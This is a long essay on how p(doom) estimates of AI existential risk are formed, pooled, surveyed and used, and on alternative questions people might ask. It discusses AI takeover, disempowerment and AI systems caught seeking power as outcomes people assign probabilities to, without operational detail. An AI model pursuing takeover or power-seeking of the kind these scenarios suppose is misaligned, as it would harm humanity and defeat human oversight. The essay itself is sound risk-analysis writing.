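People who can't check their p(doom) against results can still compare it with other people's. Researchers do this at parties, on podcasts and in surveys, but what they learn depends on how the other person arrived at their number. Critics object that the number alone doesn't show this, and that people also use p(doom) to work out who belongs to their group.

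### Counting the same evidence twice

Harms uses a jar of beans to explain the first problem. If many people guess how many beans it holds, some will guess too high and others too low, so their average is often close. This works only if people make their mistakes independently. Suppose the first person writes 1,000. The second, a well-known expert at this, is about to write 5,000 when he sees the 1,000, decides he is probably too high, and writes 3,000.

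If one person guesses 1,000, an expert whose private guess is 5,000 might see that number and write down 3,000. This may be wise if he only wants his own answer to be accurate, but it gives the first guess too much weight in the average. The two private guesses average 3,000, but the two written ones average 2,000, because the first guess counts once by itself and again as half of the expert's answer, for 75% of the total weight. Averaging all-things-considered estimates of AI risk, which already take other people's views into account, also counts some opinions several times. Harms therefore wants to average inside views, which people form before adjusting for what others think. For Hinton, that means using more than 50% instead of 10 to 20%.

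Experiments on ordinary estimation tasks have had mixed results. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* reports that people who learn each other's guesses tend to move towards the most common ones. If the group was biased to begin with, its members end up agreeing more closely on a wrong answer. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* says that other experiments have found that hearing other people's estimates improves both individual and group accuracy. People can therefore reasonably discuss their estimates, but it is a mistake to treat their agreement afterwards as if they had reached it separately.

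A standard formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose n people are equally good at estimating something, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of this many independent people:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation (ρ) of 0.5, 59 estimates provide about as much information as two independent ones. Asking more people hardly helps, because the equivalent number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/ρ, which is two in this case. Nobody knows the correlation for p(doom).

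Sam Clarke suspected that many people take their AI timelines from others. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* (2022), he worried that people were treating each other's dates as independent when all of them might come from the same ten or so people. He suggested that anyone who gives a date should also say whose view they have adopted, and thought discussions of p(doom) could benefit from the same habit. In reply, Evan Gaensbauer recalled that in 2018 more than a dozen people had told him AI would soon pass a certain milestone, which they believed because smart people they trusted were saying so. He asked a couple of them where they had heard it, and the claim traced back through others to Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Hassabis turned out to be right, but all those people together had given Gaensbauer little more evidence than Hassabis alone would have.

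Clarke (2023), in *Deference on AI timelines*, surveyed 91 forum users about whose views they relied on. They most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky came next. Clarke had expected fewer people to say they relied on their own view, and a reader suggested that some had said so because it sounds better. The survey was open to anyone and asked only about timelines, so it is weak evidence about p(doom), but it suggests that many estimates share a few sources.

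#### 241 language models

Language models are an extreme case. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) gave 241 models the main question from AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which asks how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%. The middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the AI researchers who answered the same question.

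Kauk concludes that this close agreement is unlikely to reflect 241 independent judgements. The models learned from much of the same text, which probably included published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. The answers may not be pure repetition, though, since more expensive models gave higher figures, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests testing models whose training data leaves out the published estimates. Until someone does that, a person who raises her p(doom) from 5% to 10% because the models agree may be double-counting surveys she has already read.

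People can also reuse numbers in print. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which models how AI risk and economic growth might trade off, took its p(doom) figures from PauseAI's public list. That is reasonable for illustrating a model, but a figure that appears in both places is still a single estimate.

### What Gloomer's 90% hides

Harms's second example is about a man called Gloomer, who is pessimistic by temperament. Gloomer starts with odds of 99 to 1 that humanity will go extinct in his lifetime, based on nothing in particular. He then learns about a promising technique for aligning AI. It doesn't solve the whole problem, and he doubts that anyone will solve the rest in time, but he lowers his odds of extinction to 9 to 1. If someone asks for his p(doom), he says 90%.

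Gloomer's only evidence is good news, even though his estimate sounds like bad news. His odds of extinction fell by a factor of 11, so he must think the evidence is 11 times as likely if humanity survives as if it doesn't. Suppose Iris puts extinction at 50% and hasn't heard of the technique. If she averages her estimate with Gloomer's, hers rises to 70%. If she instead asks what changed his mind, and trusts his judgement of the technique, she divides her odds by 11 and her estimate falls to about 8%.

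Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk made the same argument long before p(doom) was popular, in *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs*. Jane and James each think there is a 20% chance that a coin is biased, in which case it lands heads 75% of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane gets five heads and raises her estimate to 65%, while James gets four and raises his to 39%. Averaging would give them 52%. But Jane's flips are about 7.59 times as likely if the coin is biased, and James's are about 2.53 times as likely. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, their combined odds are

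1/4 × 7.59 × 2.53 ≈ 4.8

This is a probability of 83%, higher than either Jane or James had reached alone. Both had found evidence of bias, but averaging their probabilities would have treated James's evidence as a reason for Jane to doubt her own.

#### Problems with trading likelihood ratios

Salamon and Rayhawk warn that multiplying works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If Jane and James had watched the same flips, multiplying would make them far too confident. Averaging is safer in this respect because the result always stays between the two estimates. Suppose ten people read the same essay and each thinks it doubles the odds of doom. Someone who starts at 50% and multiplies all ten ratios ends up above 99.9%.

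Likelihood ratios are also hard to check. A forecaster can test her calibration over many forecasts, but as one forum user pointed out, there is no similar test for a claim that some survey result favours a theory 5 to 1. But a ratio can be easier to agree on than a final probability. Another user imagined two people picking a combination lock in the dark. If they learn that the first digit is 3, they can agree that the number of combinations left to try has fallen to a tenth, even if one thinks the lock has three dials and the other thinks it has ten.

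Doom covers several outcomes, so two people who agree about an alignment technique can still disagree about how strongly its success counts against doom. Suppose the technique has a 55% chance of working in tests if AI isn't going to take over, and a 5% chance if it is. For someone who fears only takeover, success in the tests is 11-to-1 evidence of safety. Someone who thinks half of the danger comes from wars fought with obedient AI would expect success 30% of the time if humanity is doomed, so her ratio is less than 2 to 1. For their ratios to mean the same thing, they would have to name a specific outcome, such as takeover, and both give ratios for that.

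Sharing the evidence behind a p(doom) is often better than sharing the number, though nobody has time to share all of it. Harms finds that asking "Why do you believe what you believe?" makes a conversation useful much faster than asking for the conclusion, and less often leads people to act baffled by each other's numbers.

A forum user called Emrik argued that when someone says AI is a certain number of years away for some technical reason, listeners may think the reason persuaded them when they are really trusting the speaker. Emrik added that listeners rarely ask whether the speaker would have mentioned the counterarguments. Clarke admitted he had done this a lot himself.

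#### Outside views without other people

A participant in the 2022 forecasting tournament objected that Harms had treated the outside view as little more than an average of other people's opinions. The participant forms his own outside view by choosing past cases to compare AI with. He asks how much weight to give what happened when modern humans met Neanderthals, or how the first governments to train a standing army kept it from staging a coup. He also considers how much damage people like Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Donald Trump have done.

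The participant conceded that some of this may count evidence twice, because other people have thought about the same cases. But he said part of it comes from his own thinking and from books whose lessons other forecasters haven't yet absorbed. Harms agreed that he had been a bit sloppy, but maintained that people should keep the two kinds of view separate. If the participant reported only an inside view, other people would lose what he had learned from history. He could instead give the estimate he reaches from arguments and past cases, then say separately how much other people's opinions change it.

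Separating one's own estimate from other people's is hard in practice. One forecaster usually states probabilities close to the ones they would give without deferring to anyone, to avoid starting a chain of deference. But they find it difficult to remove other people's influence completely, because they formed their views by talking to many people.

### P(doom) as a badge

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, King calls p(doom) a shibboleth, a word that shows which group the speaker belongs to. He writes that people who worry about AI celebrate when someone powerful uses the term, while their opponents reply with "doomer", which is catchier than any philosophical argument. He also says many people have begun to use a high number to signal membership or start a conversation. He doesn't mind in-jokes that make people feel at home, but thinks existential risk is the worst possible subject for them,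 because once the public sees "doomers" as a single group, one member's bad argument is enough to dismiss them all.

Yudkowsky compares p(doom) to an astrological sign because of how exchanging these numbers affects people's thinking. In his thread, reprinted in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says that people should work through the factual questions without pressure and arrive at a guess about the future "finally and at the very end". Someone who has introduced herself as a 70% person for two years has done this in the wrong order. If she reads a good argument for 20%, accepting it would also mean giving up part of how her friends know her.

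One reader complained that people use p(doom) to decide whom to ignore. He said that when someone's figure is too high or too low, people at the other end often say not to listen to them. He called this evaporative cooling, by analogy with a liquid that cools as its hottest molecules escape. Suppose five friends put p(doom) at 5%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 90%, an average of 43%. If the others stop listening to the friend at 5%, the average of those still talking rises to 52.5% without any new evidence.

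People can also treat an outsider's opinion as evidence for the opposite view. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on Clarke's 2022 post, gave the example of Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who doubts that current methods can lead to AGI. Miller wrote that if nobody in AI safety takes Marcus seriously, his doubts may make people in the field even more convinced that AGI is near.

Some defenders of p(doom) do judge people by their numbers. Shapira calls 0.1% a crazy value. *In partial defence of p(doom)* suggests that someone at a leading AI company who answers below 1% probably doesn't know the arguments, or is "maybe dumb in some ways". Shapira still invites such people onto his show, and the partial defence recommends explaining the situation to them. But a reader of Shapira's comment made the good objection that sanity depends on how a person forms beliefs, not on the beliefs themselves. Someone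 who reached 0.1% after months of careful work may be reasoning better than someone who copied 50% from a friend.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the number. One commenter told King that believing AI may well kill everyone is a far stronger group marker than the term p(doom). King answered that people often react to phrases more than to ideas, giving the example that they are hostile to "eugenics" but consider embryo selection seriously. A different wording might help with the public, but it would help less with someone whose friends all expect the same future.

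### How good the evidence is

Most of the evidence that people use p(doom) as a badge of group membership is testimony. King calls his post speculation, and his most specific example is a Twitter joke he couldn't find again, about people with a low p(doom) being denied access to the "EA cuddle pile" (EA stands for effective altruism). Yudkowsky has watched these communities for decades but doesn't offer data either. No published study seems to have measured whether group identity or social pressure changes the p(doom) people give.

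A 2024 ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues describes the setting more closely. They observed the AI safety community's forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, shared jargon and a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and saw a risk that members would come to think alike. People might adjust their estimates to fit in under these conditions, but observing the conditions doesn't show that anyone did.

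At a March 2026 event at Harvard, 89 people gave estimates both before and after Soares's talk and the discussion that followed. Their median estimate rose one band, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered theirs and none raised them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which Soares co-wrote, mentions that people may have felt pressure to give a higher figure after hearing the talk, though the poll's anonymity should have reduced that pressure. The newcomers may also have found the arguments convincing, and the survey can't separate the two explanations.

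An experiment could test whether social pressure affects the p(doom) people report. Researchers might ask members of the AI safety community for their p(doom), telling a random half that the answers are anonymous and the other half that colleagues will see them. If the second group's answers were closer to what its members believed their colleagues thought, that would be direct evidence of pressure.

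### A survey of safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half answered between 14% and 50%, and all answers fell between 5% and 95%.

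Anyone who compares this with other surveys needs to know who answered and what the organisers asked them:

| Group | Median | Mean | How people came to be in it | What was different about the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | 5% | 16.2% | They had published at a leading AI venue and chose to reply | It covered catastrophe from AI, with no date |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | 25% | 34% | They attended the summit and agreed to share their answers | It covered any cause, before 2100 |
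| Harvard audience before the talk, March 2026 | 40–60% band | 50.5% | They chose to attend a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | It assumed AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded |

The leaders' high figures are partly a result of selection. People who think the danger is small seldom make a career of preventing it. Emrik pointed to a similar problem in philosophy, where about 70% of philosophers of religion accept or lean towards theism, compared with 16% of respondents in a general survey of philosophers. A survey of specialists alone can't show whether they formed their beliefs by studying the subject or chose the subject because they already held those beliefs.

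Selection may also have favoured one school of thought within AI safety. A critic argued that the organisers had mostly invited people from one social and intellectual circle, which he guessed represented about 30% of thinking on the subject. He said they then recommended essays by some of its central figures, polled the attendees and presented the results as what leaders in the field think. His main example was the attendees' wish to put more resources into preventing people from using AI to seize power, a priority that several of the essays promoted. One of the organisers accepted that the group was selected but thought many people had probably answered before reading the essays. Someone else listed five schools of thought outside that circle, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine learning, and an attendee thought about two and a half of them were decently represented.

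But the leaders didn't converge on one number. Their answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points, about the same as the 23 points among the 1,321 AI researchers. Even if social pressure in this circle is strong, people can still say 5% or 95%. Some of the spread probably arose because attendees disagreed about what "disempowerment" meant in the question. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and thought such disempowerment might not be bad. Another would not count it as disempowerment if humanity deliberately handed over to a successor species that kept many human values.

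### Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* examines whether experts disagree because some don't know the arguments. Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published machine learning papers, and 111 took part. Despite the title, the results he reports are levels of agreement with nine statements, so they don't show what probability anyone gave.

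Many of the experts knew little about the theory behind the worry. For example, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in the answers. Among those who knew about "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41% of the rest.

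Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. *The Economics of p(doom)* goes a little further, citing him as showing that experts disagree partly because some have had less exposure to the arguments. But, as in AI Impacts' surveys, people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that funded the study, who would be expected both to know the terms and to worry. Field also tested his explanation more directly by giving each participant one of four short passages to read, three of which warned about the dangers of technology. Their opinions hardly changed, which doesn't support his explanation, though a few minutes' reading can't make up for years of unfamiliarity.

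Field also describes two worldviews, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and another that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The survey is better evidence that certain opinions are correlated than that people fall into two camps. People who thought future AI systems would have no goals of their own, for instance, also tended to think the risks are overstated, but answers would be correlated in this way even if people were spread evenly between the two views. Field treats agreeing that catastrophic risks are overstated and agreeing that technical researchers should be concerned about them as marks of opposite worldviews. But 43% agreed with the first statement and 77% with the second, so if the same people answered both questions, at least 20% must have agreed with both.

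At Harvard, people who knew more about the subject started with much the same estimates as people who knew less. This differs from Field's result, perhaps because everyone in the Harvard audience had chosen to come. Selection could hide a link between familiarity and concern in one survey and exaggerate it in another.

### In defence of asking

Shapira accepts much of the criticism. He says that if most people put the chance of imminent extinction from superintelligence between 10% and 90%, he would agree that p(doom) was just a dumb meme and that arguing over 30% or 70% was a waste of time. But more than a third of his guests answer outside that range, so learning whether a guest's answer falls within it provides about 0.92 bits of information on average, close to the one bit he claims. He adds that guests' views on policy often follow from their answers.

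Shapira's best example is a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who helped organise a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. After they had discussed drug regulation and other topics for more than an hour, Shapira asked each for his p(doom) if governments added no further regulation. Ball said about 0.01%, and Tegmark said over 90%.

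Ball was estimating the chance that AI systems would take control of the world and kill large numbers of people, while Tegmark was estimating the chance that humans would lose control. Ball also expected companies to hold back a model that seemed able to overthrow the government, so his figure assumed some caution that the law didn't require. Moments later, Shapira repeated Ball's 0.01% as 0.1%. Still, Ball's and Tegmark's odds differed by a factor of about 90,000. Wording probably doesn't explain most of that gap, so the answers reflect a real disagreement about what happens if nobody regulates superintelligence.

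The difference between Tegmark's and Ball's p(doom) explains less of their disagreement about policy than Shapira suggests. Ball's nightmare was tyranny, in which a small group controls AI and most people have little power over their own lives. He thought this was very likely in some form, and that licensing AI would make it substantially more likely. He could therefore have opposed Tegmark's proposal even with a much higher p(doom). Asking about the chance that regulation leads to tyranny might have revealed as much as asking about p(doom).

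*In partial defence of p(doom)* defends the number only for conversations between people who don't know each other's views. For example, the writer might ask an employee of an AI company for a number, then discuss the basic arguments if the answer is below 1%, or what someone in that job should do if it is 80%. The writer doesn't find the number very useful between two people who already know the arguments, and would rather discuss how the world might survive. The writer also concedes that people influence each other's figures, try to guess what others will say, and may avoid unusual beliefs once they know what everyone around them thinks. For these reasons, the writer doesn't recommend spreading the term.

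A participant in the 2022 tournament found it frustrating to argue about even a well-defined p(doom), but he learned from doing so that the main disagreement was over whether AI would transform the world this century. The number helped because people went on to discuss the reasons for it.

At LessOnline, a rationalist conference, Mowshowitz argued to Harms that the term "p(doom)" at least gets people's attention, and asked whether prediction markets on "P(Trump)" were bad too. Harms replied that people don't pass around the phrase P(Trump) in a way that causes confusion, and that he would probably object if they did. He also pointed to other things that had caught people's attention, such as *AI 2027*. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, reportedly made the more modest argument that debating a probability is already an improvement, because people would otherwise treat doom as a yes-or-no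 question. King, by contrast, worries that the number puts newcomers off. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

The most persuasive case for asking people for their p(doom) came from a reader of Harms's post who was uneasy about turning mass death into a meme. He had met many very smart people in AI safety who seemed cheerful and never mentioned the danger, so a listener would assume they were optimistic. Some of them thought that everyone, including the listener's children, would most likely die, but didn't bring it up because they had said it many times before or didn't want to sound like propagandists. He wrote that asking whether the risk is high doesn't help much, because climate scientists also call the risk from climate change high. Asking for a p(doom) usually gets an honest answer, he wrote, even from people who first say they don't like the question.

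Harlan Stewart, who works in communications at MIRI, gave that kind of answer in early 2026, in an interview Shapira published as *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*. He put the chance that superintelligent AI kills everyone at 60 to 90%, giving a range because he wasn't measuring anything. He said the chance of disaster would probably be over 90% if someone built it with current techniques, and that most of his optimism came from the possibility that people won't build it. Shapira then asked for a single number, this time for the chance that within a couple of decades the future holds less value than the past, and Stewart said 75%. Anyone who quotes only that number omits the fears and hopes he described in his first answer.

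## Choosing a question that fits the decision

Refining Stewart's 75% is useful only if someone would act differently on hearing 60% or 90%. The forum post *Precise P(doom) isn’t very important for prioritization or strategy* argues that often nobody would. Its writer thinks that even a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century would make AI the most important existential risk, because nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers each seem less likely than that. Within AI safety, the writer would try as many projects as possible, and quickly, whether the risk was 1% or 99%, and invites readers who disagree to name a project they would reject at 1 to 10% and fund at 90 to 99%.

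### How far a project lowers the risk

Suppose one funder puts the risk at 20% and another puts it at 90%. Both think that a project to test AI models for hidden aims would lower the risk by two percentage points, and that a conference at the same price would lower it by a tenth of a point. The tests would take the risk from 20% to 18% by one funder's estimate and from 90% to 88% by the other's, which is the same gain in humanity's chance of survival. Both funders should therefore pay for the tests rather than the conference, and they don't need to agree on the starting risk to do so.

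When explaining this in the comments, the writer mistakenly said that cutting p(doom) from 10% to 1% and cutting it from 99% to 90% would both make the future ten times as valuable in expectation. The first cut raises the chance of survival from 90% to 99%, which is only 1.1 times as high, while the second raises it from 1% to 10%, which is ten times as high. The mistake doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on both being gains of nine points.

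Funders rarely know how many points a project will remove, though. They are more likely to think that it would solve a tenth of the problem or double the odds of survival, and then the starting level affects how many points they gain:

| Starting risk | Gain if the project removes a tenth of the risk | Gain if it doubles the odds of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 point | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 5 points | 16.7 points |
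| 90% | 9 points | 8.2 points |

The ranking of projects can still be the same whatever p(doom) is. If each project removes a fixed fraction of the risk, one that removes a tenth always beats one that removes a twentieth. The post is therefore fairly convincing about choosing between similar safety projects. It is less convincing about drastic measures, since many people would support a worldwide halt to AI development if p(doom) were 90% but oppose it at 1%.

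### Where the level matters

A commenter who works on prioritisation reported the opposite experience. They would rather have reliable, widely believed estimates of the risk than billions of dollars to spend on reducing it. Such estimates would help set budgets and could even show whether an action does good or harm. For example, company leaders considering a race to build AGI have to weigh the chance that their own system gets out of control against the harm a rival might do with AGI. The writer replied that a 1% risk should already make companies and governments very cautious, at least in a perfect world.

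The simplest decision of this kind is whether to build a powerful AI system at all. Let p be the probability of catastrophe, B the benefit if things go well and L the loss if they don't. Building is worthwhile on average if

(1 − p) × B > p × L, or p < B / (B + L)

If the loss would be 19 times as large as the benefit, the threshold is 5%. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should then build, but people who put it at 10% or 90% should not, so the disagreement between those two doesn't affect the decision. A commenter on *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* uses a threshold like this when talking to ordinary people, telling them that the risk is above 1% and that a passenger plane with a 1% chance of crashing would not take off.

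The level of risk also affects how long to wait. Suppose that each year of delay removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk, but does as much harm as adding half a percentage point of risk, because other dangers continue and sick people wait longer for treatments that AI might discover. Another year of delay is then worthwhile as long as the remaining risk is above 5%. Someone who starts at 50% should wait 22 years, someone at 10% should wait seven, and someone at 4% shouldn't wait at all.

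Comparing AI with other dangers also requires an estimate of how likely each one is. A commenter called Dagon pointed out that the largest risk isn't necessarily the best one to work on, because it also matters how much people can change it. Suppose a grant could remove either a hundredth of the risk from AI or a tenth of a 0.5% risk from pandemics. The pandemic work would reduce the total risk by 0.05 percentage points. The AI work would reduce it by 0.01 points if AI risk is 1% and by 0.1 points if it is 10%. At 1%, AI would be the larger danger but the worse use of the money.

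In each of these cases a rough estimate is enough unless it falls close to the threshold. The post's author eventually agreed that what doesn't matter is better described as "precision beyond order-of-magnitude". That concedes a lot, because people disagree about the order of magnitude. Before spending months on a finer estimate, people could follow *High level overview on how to go about estimating p(doom)* and ask whether any likely result would change what they do.

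An average can also be the wrong thing to refine. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimates the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AGI at about 1.6%, but warns that averages mislead when the uncertainty is this wide. Frank expected one study to move his estimate from 10% to either 2% or 42%. Hardly any policy suits both results, so he should care more about that study than about refining the 10%.

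#### When 10 to 20% feels low

People who spend their days comparing plans can lose their sense of what level of risk is acceptable. One safety researcher gave a talk at an effective altruism conference about how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon, and later regretted the tone. The researcher put the chance of AI takeover at something like 10 to 20% if companies followed such a plan within the next ten years. The researcher considered this totally unacceptable, but it had come to feel low, partly because their estimate used to be much higher and they spent a lot of time arguing with more pessimistic people.

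The researcher noticed the mistake through conversations with Greenblatt and with Beth Barnes, who was working on safety standards for AI companies, and now thought it might be better to aim for a risk of about 1% by slowing down and demanding stronger evidence of safety. An engineer in an emergency may only be able to choose the plan with the lowest risk. A government also needs to know how high that risk is, because it may be able to prevent the emergency.

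### Yudkowsky's policy question

Yudkowsky's proposed replacement is "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" One commenter's answer evidently depends on how expensive AGI is to build, which a p(doom) would not have shown. The commenter expects any AGI to lead quickly to a superintelligence that nobody can control. If building AGI takes models far larger than today's, the commenter's minimum is a permanent worldwide halt, which China and the United States would enforce with a military treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, the commenter thinks perhaps no policy would work.

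Other readers found the question hard to interpret. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant: a United Nations treaty, American regulators' rules, a foundation's grants, or instructions magically put into the heads of the top 20 people at the top 20 AI companies. A person could think that such instructions would easily save the world but that no real institution will.

The question also leaves out how much risk is acceptable. Policies make extinction more or less likely, and a policy that reduces the risk to 50% may look nothing like one that reduces it to 1%. One person found this objection unhelpfully intellectual, like being told that a door needs a new hinge and replying that a new hinge only has a certain probability of fixing it. The response was that doors are much easier to predict. Nobody in 1920 could have named the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France in the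 next 50 years, but people could have discussed which policies would support peace, and how.

Readers who tried to guess the intended level of risk reached very different answers. One suggested that the risk from AI should be no higher than the background risk of nuclear war. Another vaguely remembered Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution with a 50% or lower chance of doom, but couldn't find the source.

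A necessary and sufficient policy may not exist. If any one of 13 measures would work, none of them is necessary. If the most realistic hope is several modest measures that work only in combination, people may overlook them because the wording suggests one dramatic act. Asking for a "minimal sufficient" policy and allowing a package of measures solves both problems.

A clearer version would be, "What is the least demanding set of measures that would bring the chance of an AI takeover by 2050 below 5%, and who would have to carry them out?" The answer still depends on a probability, so the policy question supplements risk estimates more than it replaces them. But it may be a better way to start a conversation. One commenter's argument with someone about the value of free speech went nowhere until he described the mechanisms he would like social media to have, and then they quickly agreed on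 what to do.

### Bensinger's two questions and his chart

Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, tried splitting the number in two. In 2021 he sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been

- because humanity did too little technical research on AI safety, to which the median answer was 20%
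- because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them wanted, to which the median answer was 30%

The gap between a person's answers is often more interesting than either number. One respondent put the risk from too little research at 20% and the risk from disobedient AI at 90%, explaining that research was necessary but that much else had to go right. Another put these risks at 10% and 12%, and thought that research would solve most of the problem but that the people who build AGI might ignore the research.

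The estimated risk from too little research also helps show how far the risk can fall. Bensinger suggested comparing the real world with one in which 10,000 top researchers work together for 200 years before AGI arrives. A high estimate means that research could achieve a great deal in principle, but it is little help in estimating what one more grant would achieve.

Survey respondents had trouble with the phrase "drastically less than it could have been", because it covers both a ruined future and a wonderful one that might have been better still. One tried to give an answer between the two readings, and another said that a narrower reading would lower an answer from 50% to about 15%. A reader warned against quoting the survey as evidence that experts predict a 30% chance of doom.

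Two years later, Bensinger (2023) complained in *AI Views Snapshots* that people on Twitter mostly wanted to know which tribe someone belonged to. He made a chart of about a dozen claims and invited people to mark how likely they thought each one was. Several concerned "STEM+ AI", meaning AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists. The chart had separate entries for whether such AI would be able to disempower humanity and whether it would do so. Other entries covered whether researchers would solve enough of the alignment problem, whether governments would behave reasonably, and whether never building such AI would be a tragedy.

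Audrey Tang, then a government minister in Taiwan, filled it in. Another user immediately saw that their main disagreement was about alignment and governments, and asked Tang to explain those two answers. But Tang had also marked STEM+ AI as likely to exist by 2035 and unlikely by 2100, which someone took for a contradiction. Tang meant that human scientists would improve so much by 2100 that AI would no longer be better than them.

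A chart with more questions gives people more wording to misread. One claim on Bensinger's chart was that if AI wiped out humanity and spread through the universe, the future would go about as well as if humanity had survived, or better. One user imagined a 1% chance of a great future without humans and a 40% chance with them, and couldn't tell whether the right answer was 1%, 60% or something else. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* described the chart as too complex for anything but an occasional survey of people willing to make an effort.

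### Dahlgren's five questions

Dahlgren, in *The spectrum of views on AI safety*, wants questions that people can answer at a cocktail party. In her experience, someone who asks for a p(doom) there usually just wants to hear what the other person thinks about AI safety. She suggests asking instead:

1. In what year will AI bring about a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution?
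2. If governments add no further regulation, how likely is gradual disempowerment by AI before 2050?
3. Do the main risks come from people who misuse AI or from AI systems that try to eliminate humanity?
4. How heavily should governments regulate the development of AI?
5. Should leading AI companies have to make their models freely available?

She would score each answer from −1 to 1 and use the first three as the axes of a graph, where people could find others who had answered similarly.

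The question about the main risks would prevent a common misunderstanding. In September 2026, after Hubinger's remark about extinction, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) published *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*. A reader who saw only the title might think he has no fears about AI, but he is worried that some people will use it to oppress, hurt and kill others, which his probability of extinction would not show.

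Dahlgren's wording leaves gaps, however. Gradual disempowerment needn't involve a villain or an AI system that wants to eliminate anyone, so a person who fears it most has no good answer to the question about the main risks. Someone who expects a sudden takeover could give a low probability of gradual disempowerment and look like an optimist. Answers to the last two questions also depend on values as much as on forecasts. One person may oppose free access to models because terrorists could use them, while another may support it because she fears that a few companies will hold all the power, even if both expect the same amount of harm.

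### Evidence and takeover

One commenter suggested asking, "Don't tell me what it is. What would change your p(doom)?" Two people can use their answers to judge whether further research would bring them closer to agreement. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a summary of the institute's 2023 study, reports that the sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes tended to involve lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power harmfully. The two groups were often uncertain about different things, so a finding that mattered a lot to one group might not interest the other. AI's near-term economic effects, though often discussed, didn't seem to be a strong crux.

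Asking what evidence would reassure someone can mislead if that evidence is very unlikely to appear. A person may sincerely say that a mathematical proof of safety would reassure her while thinking there is only a one-in-a-million chance of such a proof, so she should also say how likely she thinks the evidence is to appear.

Replacing p(doom) with P(AI takeover) is the smallest change. It is still a single number, but it names one outcome, which prevents some misreadings. A commenter had seen someone give a p(doom) of 45% when their figures were apparently 20% for extinction and 50% for takeover, and an outsider could easily have taken the 45% for extinction. But P(AI takeover) leaves out dictators who use obedient AI, and it still needs a date and an assumption about what people will do. Even the commenter who defended asking for it thought timelines were more useful for decisions, because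 the chance of takeover depends on the decisions people are trying to make.

| Question | What it reveals | How hard it is to answer | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's minimum policy | What a person thinks would be enough, and why | Hard, because it needs a plan and a model of the problem | People may assume different actors and different levels of remaining risk |
| Bensinger's two questions | How much of the danger comes from a lack of research | Moderate, after several notes on the wording | "Drastically less" value can describe a pleasant future |
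| Bensinger's chart | Where in an argument two people part | Slow, with about a dozen judgements | Readers may see contradictions that come from the wording |
| Dahlgren's five questions | A person's general outlook, including politics | Easy to attempt in conversation | Some fears fit none of the options |
| What would change your estimate? | Which evidence a person cares about | Moderate, since people must predict their own reactions | The evidence may be almost impossible to get |
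| P(AI takeover) | The size of one danger | Easy to state, hard to justify | It omits other dangers, and people may forget to give a date or assumed action |

Dahlgren's questions seem best for meeting a stranger, and Bensinger's chart seems best for two people with an hour to discuss a disagreement. Someone about to draft a law would get more from a repaired version of Yudkowsky's question. Nobody has tested whether any of them leads to better conversations or decisions than p(doom) does.

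### Critics who reject the danger as well as the number

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, criticise p(doom) from outside AI safety. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they accept that people may forecast extinction as an academic exercise or to guide private decisions, but they object to governments acting on the results. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that forecasters can't supply one.

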